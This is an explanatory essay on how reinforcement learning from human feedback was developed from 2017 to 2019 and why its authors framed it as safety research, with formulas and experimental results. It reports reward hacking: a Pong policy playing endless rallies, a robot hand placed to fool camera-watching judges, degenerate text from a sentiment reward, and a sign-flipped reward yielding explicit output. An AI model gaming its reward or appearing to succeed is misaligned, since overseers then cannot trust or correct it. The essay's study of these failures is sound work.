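# Why early learning from human feedback was presented as AI alignment research

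## Background: the method, the two laboratories and the question

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior. People compare two or more examples of that behavior and pick the best. A second model learns to predict their picks, and the system then learns to behave in ways that this model scores highly. Companies use the method to turn language models, which on their own only continue a piece of text, into assistants such as ChatGPT.

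The researchers who scaled this method up to modern neural networks published it as safety work. Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray announced the results in the OpenAI post *Learning from human preferences* (2017). They called such techniques a step toward safe AI systems and described the project as typical of the safety team's work. DeepMind, OpenAI's partner in the project, had published its own post, *Learning through human feedback* (2017), a day earlier. In it, Leike, Martic and Legg presented the method as the first result of a collaboration on "technical AI Safety".

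Nothing in the experiments was dangerous, and nothing in them was for sale. The systems played Atari games and moved simulated robots. Yet five years later the same basic method went into ChatGPT, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, credits it with making that product's success possible. Lambert also gives the method a fairly ordinary origin, as a way to solve problems that are hard to specify. So why did the people who developed it call it safety research, and later alignment research? (Alignment, broadly, means making an AI system pursue what people want it to.)

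### Rewards, policies and reward models

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error. A model, called the policy, chooses actions. A rule, called the reward function, gives those actions a numerical reward, and training changes the policy so that actions that earned a high reward become more likely. An Atari game already keeps score, so it comes with a reward function. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues observed that RL's recent successes had come in domains with a clear reward of this sort.

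Most tasks have no built-in score. One of their examples was a robot cleaning a table. The robot can't sense cleanliness directly, so someone must write a formula that turns its camera images and joint angles into a number that rises as the table gets cleaner. If the designer rewards the robot for every object that leaves the tabletop, it can earn full reward by sweeping the dinner plates onto the floor. The designer can subtract points for broken plates, but the robot may still throw away someone's unread mail.

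Hand-written rewards sometimes work. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a one-line reward function to make a simulated robot do a backflip. It rewarded the robot for rolling backward, and rewarded it more the higher the robot was. The robot did flip, but the researchers thought it looked much less elegant than the one they had trained on human feedback.

A person could instead show the robot what to do, but that is hard when the robot has many joints and a body nothing like a human one. A person could also watch the robot and supply the reward moment by moment, but the RL systems of 2017 needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to watch that much would have been prohibitively expensive.

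A reward model spares the person from having to judge everything the robot does. It is a separate neural network, which Christiano and colleagues called a reward predictor, trained to predict the person's judgments. In the table example, the robot acts under its current policy, and every so often a person sees two clips of it, each a second or two long, and says which looks more like cleaning a table. The reward model is adjusted until its scores match the person's choices so far as closely as possible, while ordinary RL trains the policy to raise those scores. Because the policy keeps changing, it keeps producing behavior that no one has judged, so the person has to keep comparing clips. The person only needs to be able to recognize a cleaner table. Christiano and colleagues also found that in some domains people could compare two clips more easily than they could score one.

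That design was still in use in 2026, when Asghari, Chute and colleagues at what is now Google DeepMind fitted a reward model to data about choices and used its scores to update a language model (*Efficient Exploration at Scale*). Their method learned more from each choice than earlier methods had.

### Why a wrong reward worried safety researchers

A robot that throws out the mail is a nuisance, but by 2016 a number of researchers thought the same mistake could be far worse in a more capable system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a machine much more capable than people could do catastrophic harm by pursuing an objective its makers had chosen badly. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was making a similar case to AI researchers.

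Taylor et al. (2016) illustrated the worry with a medical example. Someone asks a machine to find a cure for Parkinson's disease, and it plans to multiply robotic laboratories, which would run experiments quickly but do great damage to the biosphere. The person wanted a cure without anything drastic. But nobody knows how to write "without anything drastic" as a formula, and Taylor et al. wrote that simple attempts at such objectives usually turn out on inspection to reward something unintended.

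Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) thought that talk of superintelligence tended to become speculative and imprecise, so in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* they preferred to discuss accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behavior that comes from poor design of a machine learning system. Their running example was another cleaning robot, this one in an office, and they sorted its possible accidents by where the design had gone wrong.

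The designer may have written down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across the room will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer can penalize broken vases, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. A general penalty on change also fails, at least in its simplest form, because a robot that loses points whenever the room differs from its starting state has an incentive to stop everyone else from changing the room. Amodei and colleagues called these problems negative side effects. They called a related failure reward hacking, in which the system finds an easy way to collect the reward that defeats its purpose. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can disable its own vision.

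In other cases the designer has a good way to judge the robot's work but cannot use it often. The robot should throw out stray candy wrappers but set stray cellphones aside. It could ask the people in the office whether they have lost anything, but it could not keep asking all day. Amodei and colleagues called this problem scalable oversight. (The phrase later came to cover the harder problem of judging AI work that people cannot reliably check without help.) Google Research's plain-language summary from the same month, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, gives the example of a system that gets human feedback as it works and has to use it efficiently. The 2017 method fits that description closely, since it uses a reward model to apply a small amount of human judgment over a long course of training.

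RLHF has less to do with the remaining two problems, which concern learning itself. A robot trying out mopping strategies should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet, and a robot trained in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Google's summary described the five problems as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". Amodei and colleagues expected the danger to grow as systems gained autonomy, and they thought that a system that only gives people recommendations usually has fairly limited potential for harm. A program that writes text ranks low by that measure, so it is a little surprising that safety researchers soon applied the method to language models.

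Near the start of the 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues cited Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems* on AI safety concerns. They wrote that if people could communicate their actual objectives to AI systems, that would be a significant step toward addressing those concerns. They were right to limit the claim, since a learned reward can also be wrong, and some of the systems in their experiments found ways to exploit it. In the abstract, they also gave a more practical motive, that RL systems can be useful in the real world only if people can convey complex goals to them.

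### The people and the dates

Six people wrote the 2017 paper. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown worked on it at OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory founded as a nonprofit less than two years earlier. Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked at DeepMind, a London laboratory that Legg had co-founded and Google had bought in 2014. Brown soon moved to Google Brain, another Google laboratory. The version presented at a conference in December 2017 lists that affiliation, with a note that Brown did the work while at OpenAI.

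Two of the six, Amodei and Christiano, had also helped to write *Concrete Problems* the year before, when Amodei was at Google Brain and Christiano was at the University of California, Berkeley. So the list of safety problems and the new method were linked partly because some of the same people worked on both. According to AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and went on to research alignment at OpenAI.

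Christiano dates his first post on the idea to 2015 (*Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, 2023). In those years he kept a blog on what he called AI control, with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The website Arbital has an undated copy of one early post, *Efficient feedback*, which already contains the core of the method. Christiano wrote that training a question-answering system to copy human answers forces it to answer as a human would, even where it could give a clearer answer in its own way. People could rate its answers instead, but every new system would then need new ratings. One remedy was to train an evaluator to predict the ratings and let the evaluator train the system, with both learning in parallel. He was unsure whether the evaluator should score answers or compare them. Comparisons would still work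 as the system improved, while people would have to keep readjusting a scale of scores. He thought the approach was "very straightforward", but that making it work well would be a challenge.

Christiano and colleagues cited a long line of earlier work on RL from human ratings and rankings, going back at least to 2009. They said that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as papers that Riad Akrour and others had published in 2012 and 2014, and that their own contribution was to scale it up to deep neural networks and much more complex behavior. The algorithm already had a place in ordinary machine learning, so it can't alone explain why the work was labeled safety research.

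The main dates are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Christiano publishes a first post on the idea |
| June 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appears |
| June 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind publish the method, with tests on Atari games and simulated robots |
| September 2019 | OpenAI researchers apply it to GPT-2, a language model |
| September 2020 | OpenAI researchers use it to train models that summarize text |
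| 2022 | OpenAI introduces InstructGPT, a family of models that follow instructions, and in November releases ChatGPT |

InstructGPT established what Lambert treats as the standard recipe. First, supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained language model to imitate example answers. Paid workers called labelers then choose between answers the model has written. A reward model learns from their choices, and RL trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

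Lambert gives an example of what such training changes. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", a strong model without this training named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. A model that had gone through RLHF and the other late stages of training named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

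In 2026, RLHF is one part of what developers call post-training, alongside supervised fine-tuning and a newer kind of RL on problems whose answers a computer can check. Lambert writes that RLHF mostly shapes style and subtle preferences. Some leading companies still use human judges, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its Claude models lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers. Lambert notes that many newer teams instead use judgments from AI or ready-made reward models.

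There are three explanations for why the early work was called safety research. Christiano's own is that learning from human judgments was a necessary first step toward supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. The second is that the authors worked on the laboratories' safety teams, and the teams' purposes and vocabulary shaped how they described what they built. The third comes from critics, who hold that the work mainly made AI systems more useful and profitable, and that calling it safety or alignment obscured its commercial nature.

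## The 2017 experiments with games and simulated robots

Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017 and thought building the method would be a worthwhile first project. That July, Amodei told the podcast host Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that OpenAI's safety team so far consisted of himself and Christiano, with a third researcher due within weeks.

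Christiano first considered having a program, rather than people, judge the behavior. This would have been enough to show that a system could learn from an affordable number of judgments. Amodei, who was his manager, persuaded him that going straight to human feedback would be more compelling. Christiano later recalled that most machine learning researchers he had talked to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so results from real people would be harder for them to dismiss.

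Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and also wrote a simulated judge that always preferred whichever clip had earned more of the task's real reward. Using the simulated judge cost almost nothing, so the researchers could repeat those experiments several times and test variations on the method.

### How a choice between two clips becomes a reward

The policy acts, a person compares clips, and the reward model is refitted, all at the same time. The policy keeps training while the person decides, and it receives each new version of the reward model as it becomes available.

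The researchers used one standard RL algorithm for Atari and another for the simulated robots, with settings that already worked well on such tasks. The only RL setting they adjusted was a bonus for varied behavior in the robot tasks, because a policy that stops exploring too early can miss changes in which behavior the reward model scores highly.

For each pair, the person could choose the left clip or the right one, call it a tie, or click "can't tell", in which case the system discarded the pair. The instructions told contractors to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they could see in it. They were to ignore whether one player had more lives left or had reached a later level. Contractors working on Atari first played the game for five minutes and had a line or so of guidance on each game. In BeamRider, for example, shooting enemy ships was good and getting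 shot was very bad.

A click reveals which clip won but not by how much, so the researchers needed a rule that connected rewards to choices. They took one from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which estimates scores from paired comparisons. The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip. Call the sum of those numbers *R*(A) for clip A and *R*(B) for clip B. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is then

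$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

Suppose the sums are 3 and 2. Since e³ is about 20.1 and e² is about 7.4, the chance that the person picks A is 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or about 73%. Sums of 103 and 102 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

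Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people actually made. The researchers measured the misfit with a standard formula called cross-entropy loss, which for a single comparison is

$$\text{loss} = -\left[\mu_A \ln P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \ln P(B \succ A)\right]$$

If the person picked A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0. These values swap if the person picked B, and both are one half for a tie. With the sums of 3 and 2, the loss is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. A choice the reward model rated unlikely therefore changes the model more than a choice it rated likely, and a tie pulls the two sums together. The total loss is the sum of the losses over all the comparisons.

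The plain formula handles careless clicks badly. If A's sum exceeds B's by 10, the formula gives B less than one chance in 20,000 of being chosen, so a single mistaken click on B produces a very large loss, and training may distort the reward model to account for it. People do make such mistakes, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time, with those answers split evenly between the two clips. A prediction of 73% then becomes 0.9 × 73% + 5%, or about 71%. No choice can have a predicted probability below 5%, which caps the loss from any one click at about 3.

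### Which questions to ask

The researchers trained three reward models instead of one, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and averaged their scores. They also used the three models to choose which comparisons to ask for. The system collected ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed the person the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. The researchers expected a person's answer to add little if the models' predictions already matched.

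Choosing pairs this way was sensible but did not work very well. In some tasks, it gave worse results than choosing them at random. Some of the same people wrote a follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). They found that the method was no better than random choice and slowed down updates to the reward model, so they went back to picking clips at random.

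Some other design choices mattered more. The researchers asked many questions at the start, when the policy was still acting at random, and gradually fewer later, so that the reward model was reasonably good early on but could still adapt as the policy changed. In the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from numerical scores, even though the simulated judge could give every clip's exact score. Christiano and colleagues thought this was probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In Atari, where they recorded little more than whether a reward was positive or negative, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

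Clip length was a compromise. People needed a moment to understand what was happening in any clip, so very short clips used their time inefficiently. Longer clips taught the reward model more per comparison but less per frame. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which judging time increased linearly with length.

### Robots

The first tests used tasks that already had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the policy and used only to measure its performance. Some robot tasks normally end when the robot falls over, which by itself reveals that falling matters, so the researchers removed those endings. They also covered the on-screen score in Atari games.

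The experiments included eight robot tasks in a physics simulator. In five of them, a robot with legs or a jointed body had to travel to the right. In two others, a single or double pendulum had to stay upright, and in the last, an arm had to reach a dot. With 700 human comparisons per task, the method performed nearly as well as ordinary RL with the real reward on all eight, though training was less stable. Human comparisons ranged from half as effective as the simulated judge's to equally effective, depending on the task.

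On a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, feedback from people worked better than feedback from the simulated judge. The instructions had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which turned out to be a useful hint about how to walk. The task's reward function also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

With 1,400 comparisons from the simulated judge, the method did slightly better than RL with the real reward, even though the judge's answers contained no information except which clip had more of that reward. The researchers suggested that the reward model gives credit to any behavior that usually leads to reward, so the policy gets feedback sooner. One of the three reviewers of Christiano and colleagues' paper for the 2017 conference called the result highly unexpected and found this explanation unsatisfying. Another reviewer suspected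 that the human judges were responding partly to how promising a situation looked, not only to the reward in the clip.

### Atari games

The seven Atari games were harder, and the researchers collected 5,500 human comparisons for each. They also trained policies on comparisons from the simulated judge. With 3,300 of these simulated comparisons, the policies for BeamRider and Pong matched ordinary RL or came close. The policies for Seaquest and Qbert eventually got near that level, but more slowly. Those for Space Invaders and Breakout improved substantially but never reached it.

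Human comparisons generally worked about as well as simulated ones, or slightly worse. Often they worked about as well as 40% fewer simulated comparisons. Mistakes probably explain some of the gap, and disagreements between contractors working on the same game may also contribute. Contractors also worked at irregular times, so their comparisons could be concentrated on whatever the policy was doing at those times.

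The clear failure was Qbert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid changing the color of its blocks. With human feedback, the policy never learned to clear the first level. The researchers thought that short clips of Qbert might be too confusing to judge. In their post for DeepMind, Leike and colleagues wrote that the method also did not work at all on Breakout, a harsher assessment than the paper's.

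The result was the opposite in Enduro, a game in which the player drives a car and has to overtake others. A policy that starts out driving at random almost never passes anyone, so ordinary RL gets very little reward to learn from. The contractors gave credit for any progress toward passing a car, so the policy trained on their choices beat A3C, the standard RL algorithm used as the baseline, and did about as well as DQN, another standard algorithm. Leike and colleagues described its play as superhuman.

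Human feedback can't help much, however, if the policy never does anything worth preferring. Ibarz and colleagues made no progress with comparisons alone on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that are notoriously hard to explore. They had to start the policy off with demonstrations by an expert player.

The results from human feedback deserve some caution because each came from a single training run, while those from simulated feedback were averages over five runs for the robots and three for the games. RL results can vary a lot between runs, so a gap between human and simulated feedback on any one game may be luck. On two of the robot tasks, one of the authors gave the feedback because time was short. Still, the method worked on most of the fifteen tasks, and luck on a few of them would not change the main finding.

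### Backflips and other new behaviors

An Atari score is easy to compute, so training a system to play Pong doesn't require human feedback. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the ultimate purpose of using human feedback was to handle tasks with no reward function, and they tested their method on three such tasks.

The best-known example is the backflip learned by Hopper, a simulated robot with a single jointed leg. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, it could flip, land upright and do it again. According to OpenAI, the policy accumulated about 70 hours of experience in that time, because the simulation ran much faster than real life. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. In the racing game Enduro, the policy learned after about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. It did so for a good part of each game,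 although changes in the background scenery disrupted this behavior.

The researchers could judge these results only by watching them, since there was no score. They had also supplied all the comparisons for the three new behaviors themselves. Leike and colleagues somewhat obscured this by giving backflips as an example of what feedback from a non-expert could teach. The evidence that non-experts could train a policy came from the games and the standard robot tasks, where the contractors worked from instructions.

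### What the feedback cost

Published figures differ on the share of behavior that people had to review. Christiano and colleagues give less than 1% in their paper's abstract and in the conference's copy of the paper, but about 0.1% in the abstract on the conference website. The figure is also about 0.1% in DeepMind's post. Amodei gave both numbers in one sentence when he described the work to Wiblin.

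A rough calculation shows that the larger figure is more accurate for these experiments. In the Atari experiments, each comparison showed two clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 comparisons covered 275,000 steps, or about 0.55% of the 50 million steps of training. For the backflip, 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips come to 45 minutes out of 70 hours, or about 1%. It is unclear where 0.1% came from, though it matches a remark at the end of the paper that the reward model cut the need for human interaction by "roughly 3 orders of magnitude".

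Christiano wanted to show that a small amount of human feedback could guide a much larger amount of training. In the Atari experiments, about five hours of human work was enough to guide 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours of play. A day on a rented machine cost about $25, and five hours of labor at the US minimum wage cost about $36. Because these costs were already similar, the researchers argued that there was little to gain from reducing the number of comparisons further.

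That argument is stronger for Atari than in general. Anyone can learn to judge Pong in five minutes, but each comparison would cost far more for a task that only a doctor or a programmer can judge. Leike and colleagues gave a less favorable assessment than the paper's, writing that several hundred to several thousand comparisons was still too many for real-world problems.

One conference reviewer called the algorithm a trivial extension of earlier work on learning from preferences, and another found the contribution rather incremental. These were reasonable criticisms of the algorithm, but the open question was whether the method was practical, and the experiments settled much of that doubt. OpenAI then made the method easy to copy by releasing a free version, announced in *Gathering human feedback*, with fewer than 1,000 lines of code apart from the RL agents. A later survey of the method's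 weaknesses, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* (2023), credits the 2017 paper with popularizing the standard form of RLHF.

### Two failures

The authors also published cases in which the method went wrong, which were at least as interesting for safety research as the backflip.

One experiment tested whether the judge had to stay involved throughout training. The researchers gathered all the comparisons at the beginning. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but did not try to score any. It hit the ball back and forth in extremely long rallies, repeating the same movements.

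Leike and colleagues explained how this can happen. Once the feedback stops, the reward model has to estimate the value of any new situation. If the estimate is too high, RL pushes the policy toward that situation. In the Pong test, the early comparisons all showed an unskilled player. From these, the reward model evidently learned that letting the ball past is bad, but not that the goal is to send it past the opponent.

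The comparisons in this test came from the simulated judge, which never made a mistake, so human error cannot explain why the reward model was wrong about the behavior that came later.

Leike and colleagues called this reward hacking, the term *Concrete Problems* had used a year earlier for a cleaning robot that disables its own vision. Learning a reward from people had not eliminated the problem. The behavior also suggested that the risk grows as a system improves, because the system moves further from anything people have checked. In Pong, the remedy was to keep asking people questions, since the rallies appeared only when the questions stopped. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally have to give feedback throughout training. Leike and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because a person who keeps watching can spot and correct bad behavior, which they considered a crucial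 part of any safety system.

Keeping a person involved does not help if the person is mistaken. OpenAI described a robot that was meant to grasp an object while people judged it through a camera. The policy learned to place the robot's hand between the camera and the object, so that the robot only appeared to be grasping it. People marked those clips as better, so training reinforced this behavior. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

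The only information the method gets about whether the hand is holding the object is whether a person thinks so. If a policy can win approval more easily by appearing to succeed than by succeeding, RL will tend to produce that behavior. The robot had no intent to deceive anyone. More comparisons would not have helped, because people looking at the same picture would have kept making the same error. The reward model may even have been predicting their choices perfectly.

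The grasping failure is the more worrying of the two for anyone thinking about more capable systems. The researchers knew what a real grasp looks like, so they noticed the problem and could fix it by drawing some lines. A similar failure would have been much harder to catch in work they did not understand well enough to check, and Christiano's main reason for the project was to prepare for that case.

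### Safety work or just machine learning?

When Wiblin asked whether OpenAI had made progress on the problems in *Concrete Problems*, Amodei cited this paper and said that it addressed reward hacking and scalable supervision (his term here for scalable oversight). He called it "one little bit of progress" on one safety problem, and he mentioned AI systems that trick people as a problem still to be solved.

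*Conversation with Dario Amodei*, a summary of another conversation that month by the blogger jefftk (2017), gives his argument for working on the problem early. Amodei thought researchers had put most of their effort into making systems that predict and act, and much less into giving them complicated goals. He thought this mainly limited the systems' usefulness for the time being, but could become dangerous if their abilities got far ahead of people's experience in specifying goals. He also wanted safety research to be worth doing as ordinary machine learning, even for someone who did not care about the long term, because researchers could then find out whether their ideas worked.

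Amodei told Wiblin that some colleagues at OpenAI finally understood from the paper how one could do safety research now. Others, he said, thought it was machine learning and could not see how it related to artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He conceded that they might turn out to be right, since future systems might be so different that the method had no bearing on their safety. In that case, he would be content to have done some useful machine learning.

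He gave Wiblin two examples of goals too complicated to write down as a formula. One was to carry on a good conversation. The other was to be an effective personal assistant, which means scheduling things for people and making their lives easier without passing their private information to their boss. Neither had much to do with robots or Atari.

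## The 2019 experiments with GPT-2

Christiano considered language models the most important setting for studying RLHF, and he tried them the same summer the Atari results came out. Alec Radford, who went on to develop OpenAI's GPT models, helped him build a prototype. It used an LSTM, a kind of neural network that was standard for text at the time but was soon replaced by a newer design, the transformer. The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up.

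Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI that summer. He later told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, that Christiano was already writing down schemes for AI that would work through problems in words. Irving had thought that spelling out so much reasoning would be too slow. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, helped change his mind because it played better than anyone by combining explicit search with learned intuition. By 2018 he expected RL on language models to lead to artificial general intelligence.

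Irving wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In 2018 he started a larger team to work on language models. Christiano had hoped to finish a first version in the first half of that year, but the team published it in September 2019. The team had to build a lot of software for training large language models while colleagues were still developing GPT-2.

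Daniel Ziegler joined OpenAI as a research engineer in 2018, having left a doctorate at Stanford after two weeks. That November, he told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *PhD or programming?*, that the safety team had about six people and was applying the idea behind the backflip to natural language. *Concrete Problems* had treated programs that only make recommendations as fairly harmless, but Ziegler expected powerful systems that might only recommend steps for people to take, yet do so much reasoning of their own first that people would find them very hard to oversee. That worry makes a program that writes text a reasonable thing to study.

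Irving (2019) gave another reason in *Safety at OpenAI*, a set of slides from that April. The team wanted AI systems to be moral and honest but had no satisfactory formal definition of either word, so it proposed to ask people many questions and train a reward model on the answers. Honesty could not be studied in a system that only plays Pong, because such a system has no opportunity to lie.

The models also had to be good enough. In a conversation that Anthropic recorded among its founders, several of whom had worked at OpenAI in these years, one of them said that running RLHF on language models was "the whole reason" for scaling them up, because the earlier models weren't smart enough. This was a recollection from years later and is probably too strong, but it is consistent with the failure of the 2017 prototype and with the results on Montezuma's Revenge, where comparisons were useless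 because the policy never did anything worth preferring. A model like GPT-2 writes passable English before anyone gives it feedback, so people can make useful comparisons from the start.

### Choosing the best of four

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, about half the size of the largest version. Three of the eight authors, Amodei, Christiano and Brown, had also co-written the 2017 paper.

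The policy wrote four responses to each prompt, and a labeler picked the best. Reading the prompt takes time, so the researchers got more for their money by showing four responses instead of two. The labelers were mostly freelancers who worked through Scale AI, a company that sells labeled data. The team had first asked them for ratings from 1 to 10, but good labelers often used the scale differently from one another, and ratings drifted as the policy changed. Christiano had foreseen this drift in his early post on feedback.

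The reward model was a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer, which gave a whole response a single score instead of predicting the next word. This let it start with everything GPT-2 had learned about language. Its formula extends the one from 2017 to four options. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of response *y* to prompt *x*, the predicted probability that the labeler picks response *b* is

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{e^{r(x,y_0)} + e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)} + e^{r(x,y_3)}}$$

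and the loss, averaged over all the labelers' choices, is

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\ln P(b)$$

Suppose the four scores are 2, 1, 1 and 0. The model then gives the first response a 53% chance of being picked and the last one about 7%. If the labeler picks the first, the loss is 0.63, and if the labeler picks the last, it is 2.63. (The paper prints the loss without its minus sign. This must be a slip, because a model that minimized that version would learn to predict the wrong choices.)

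The researchers then trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RL algorithm that makes high-scoring responses more likely while limiting how much each update changes the policy. The policy generated 2 million responses in a full run, but no run used more than 60,000 human choices, so most of the judgments again came from the reward model.

### The KL penalty

The policy did not train on the reward model's score alone. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

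$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the policy writes response *y* to prompt *x*, and ρ(*y*|*x*) is the same probability for the starting model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the policy has not changed.

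Suppose the reward model gives a summary a score of 1.5, and the policy has become 1,000 times as likely to write it as the starting model was. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9. The researchers set β to 0.1 for news articles, so the penalty is 0.69 and the final reward is 0.81. A plainer summary that scores 1.0, and that the policy is no more likely to write than before, has no penalty, so its reward of 1.0 is higher. For Reddit posts they set β to 0.03, which reduces the penalty to 0.21 and gives the first summary the higher reward, 1.29. These gaps are meaningful because the researchers scaled the scores so that the starting model's own responses had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

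The formula also has an exact best solution, which multiplies each response's original probability by *e* raised to the power *r*/β and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. A response that GPT-2 would almost never have written therefore needs a very high score to become common.

Runs with the same β sometimes ended up at quite different distances from the starting model, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, the researchers instead set a target distance, and the program raised or lowered β by up to 2% at a time to reach it. For one task, with responses of 24 tokens (words or pieces of words), the target was a KL divergence of 10. At that distance, a typical response was about 22,000 times as likely as under the starting model, which works out to about 1.5 times as likely for each token.

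The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text that people have judged, where the reward model's scores are most reliable. In Pong, a policy had moved beyond the behavior people had judged and ended up playing endless rallies. The penalty also encourages variety in the policy's text.

To find out what happens without a penalty for diverging from GPT-2, the researchers trained a policy to score highly on a program that rates how positive a piece of text is. The policy produced nearly the same gibberish for every prompt, beginning "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The program rated such text 99.97% likely to be positive. Rewarding variety instead of similarity to GPT-2 only produced different gibberish.

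Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and others, who had used it to generate music and dialogue. They also noted that, in the same year, a group led by Florian Böhm had learned a reward function from human evaluations of summaries and optimized it with RL.

### Happier and more vivid stories

The first two tasks were about style. The policy received a short passage from a book and continued it for about a sentence. In one task, the labelers chose the most "positive and happy" continuation, and in the other the most "vividly descriptive". They judged only those qualities, so the researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the story coherent and on topic.

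On 1,024 new passages, a majority of three labelers preferred the model trained on 5,000 choices to the starting model 88% of the time for happiness and 86% of the time for description. Models trained on 20,000 choices did about equally well. Models also did no worse when the researchers collected all the choices in advance, from the starting model's text. That approach had sometimes failed in Pong, but style was probably easier to learn, since models like GPT-2 can learn the difference between positive and negative text from very few examples, and the penalty kept the policy close to the starting model.

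The researchers also trained a policy on scores from a program that had learned to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Labelers preferred the policy trained on human choices 77% of the time. The samples suggest this was because the policy trained on reviews wrote like a satisfied customer. In one passage, a woman named Ailia stands up, as calmly as she can, in front of a man named Gunnar. The policy trained on reviews continued, "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." The policy trained on human choices had Gunnar smile at Ailia and wait for her to smile back.

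The policy may have learned this too strongly, since seven of its nine happy continuations in the paper mention a smile.

### The night the reward was reversed

In one training run, a bug introduced while reorganizing the code reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy got higher rewards for text the labelers would like less. This would normally have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The two reversals evidently canceled out in the penalty, which therefore still kept the policy close to natural English.

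The instructions for the happiness task told labelers to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, however cheerful it was, and the reward model learned to do the same. A bug had flipped the sign of the reward, so the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, no matter how innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep during the training run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

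Ziegler and colleagues thought it remarkable that the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". A reward model that can identify text people like can also identify text they strongly dislike, so flipping the sign of the reward can be enough to train a language model to produce the disliked text. The KL penalty made the problem worse in this case because it kept the output fluent.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" suggested a mechanism like the Andon cord in Toyota's car factories, which workers can pull to stop the production line. It would have let any labeler halt the training. Leike and colleagues had expected an observer to correct bad behavior in much this way. But a labeler who can only choose the best of four obscene paragraphs cannot report that all four are terrible, and with the sign reversed, even an accurate choice would push the policy the wrong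 way.

### Summaries that copy

Summarizing was much harder to teach. The researchers used news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail collection and Reddit posts from the TL;DR collection, which is named after the abbreviation ("too long; didn't read") that Reddit users put before a summary of their own post. GPT-2 will attempt a summary if "TL;DR:" is added to the end of a text. The researchers trained their main models on 60,000 choices for each collection.

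The researchers gathered the labelers' choices throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times. Training paused if the labelers fell behind. For comparison, the researchers also trained GPT-2 by supervised fine-tuning on the human-written summaries in each dataset, and trained another model by supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF. Their simplest comparison copied the first three sentences of the text.

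Three labelers then chose between summaries of 1,024 texts from each collection. The table shows how often the majority preferred the summary from the model trained with RLHF alone.

| Compared with | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with no further training | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 after supervised fine-tuning | 97% | 80% |
| GPT-2 after supervised fine-tuning and RLHF | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
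| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The 2019 language model's 96% win rate against human writers should arouse suspicion, especially because the model lost to a very simple rule. Ziegler and colleagues themselves called the result against human writers worrisome.

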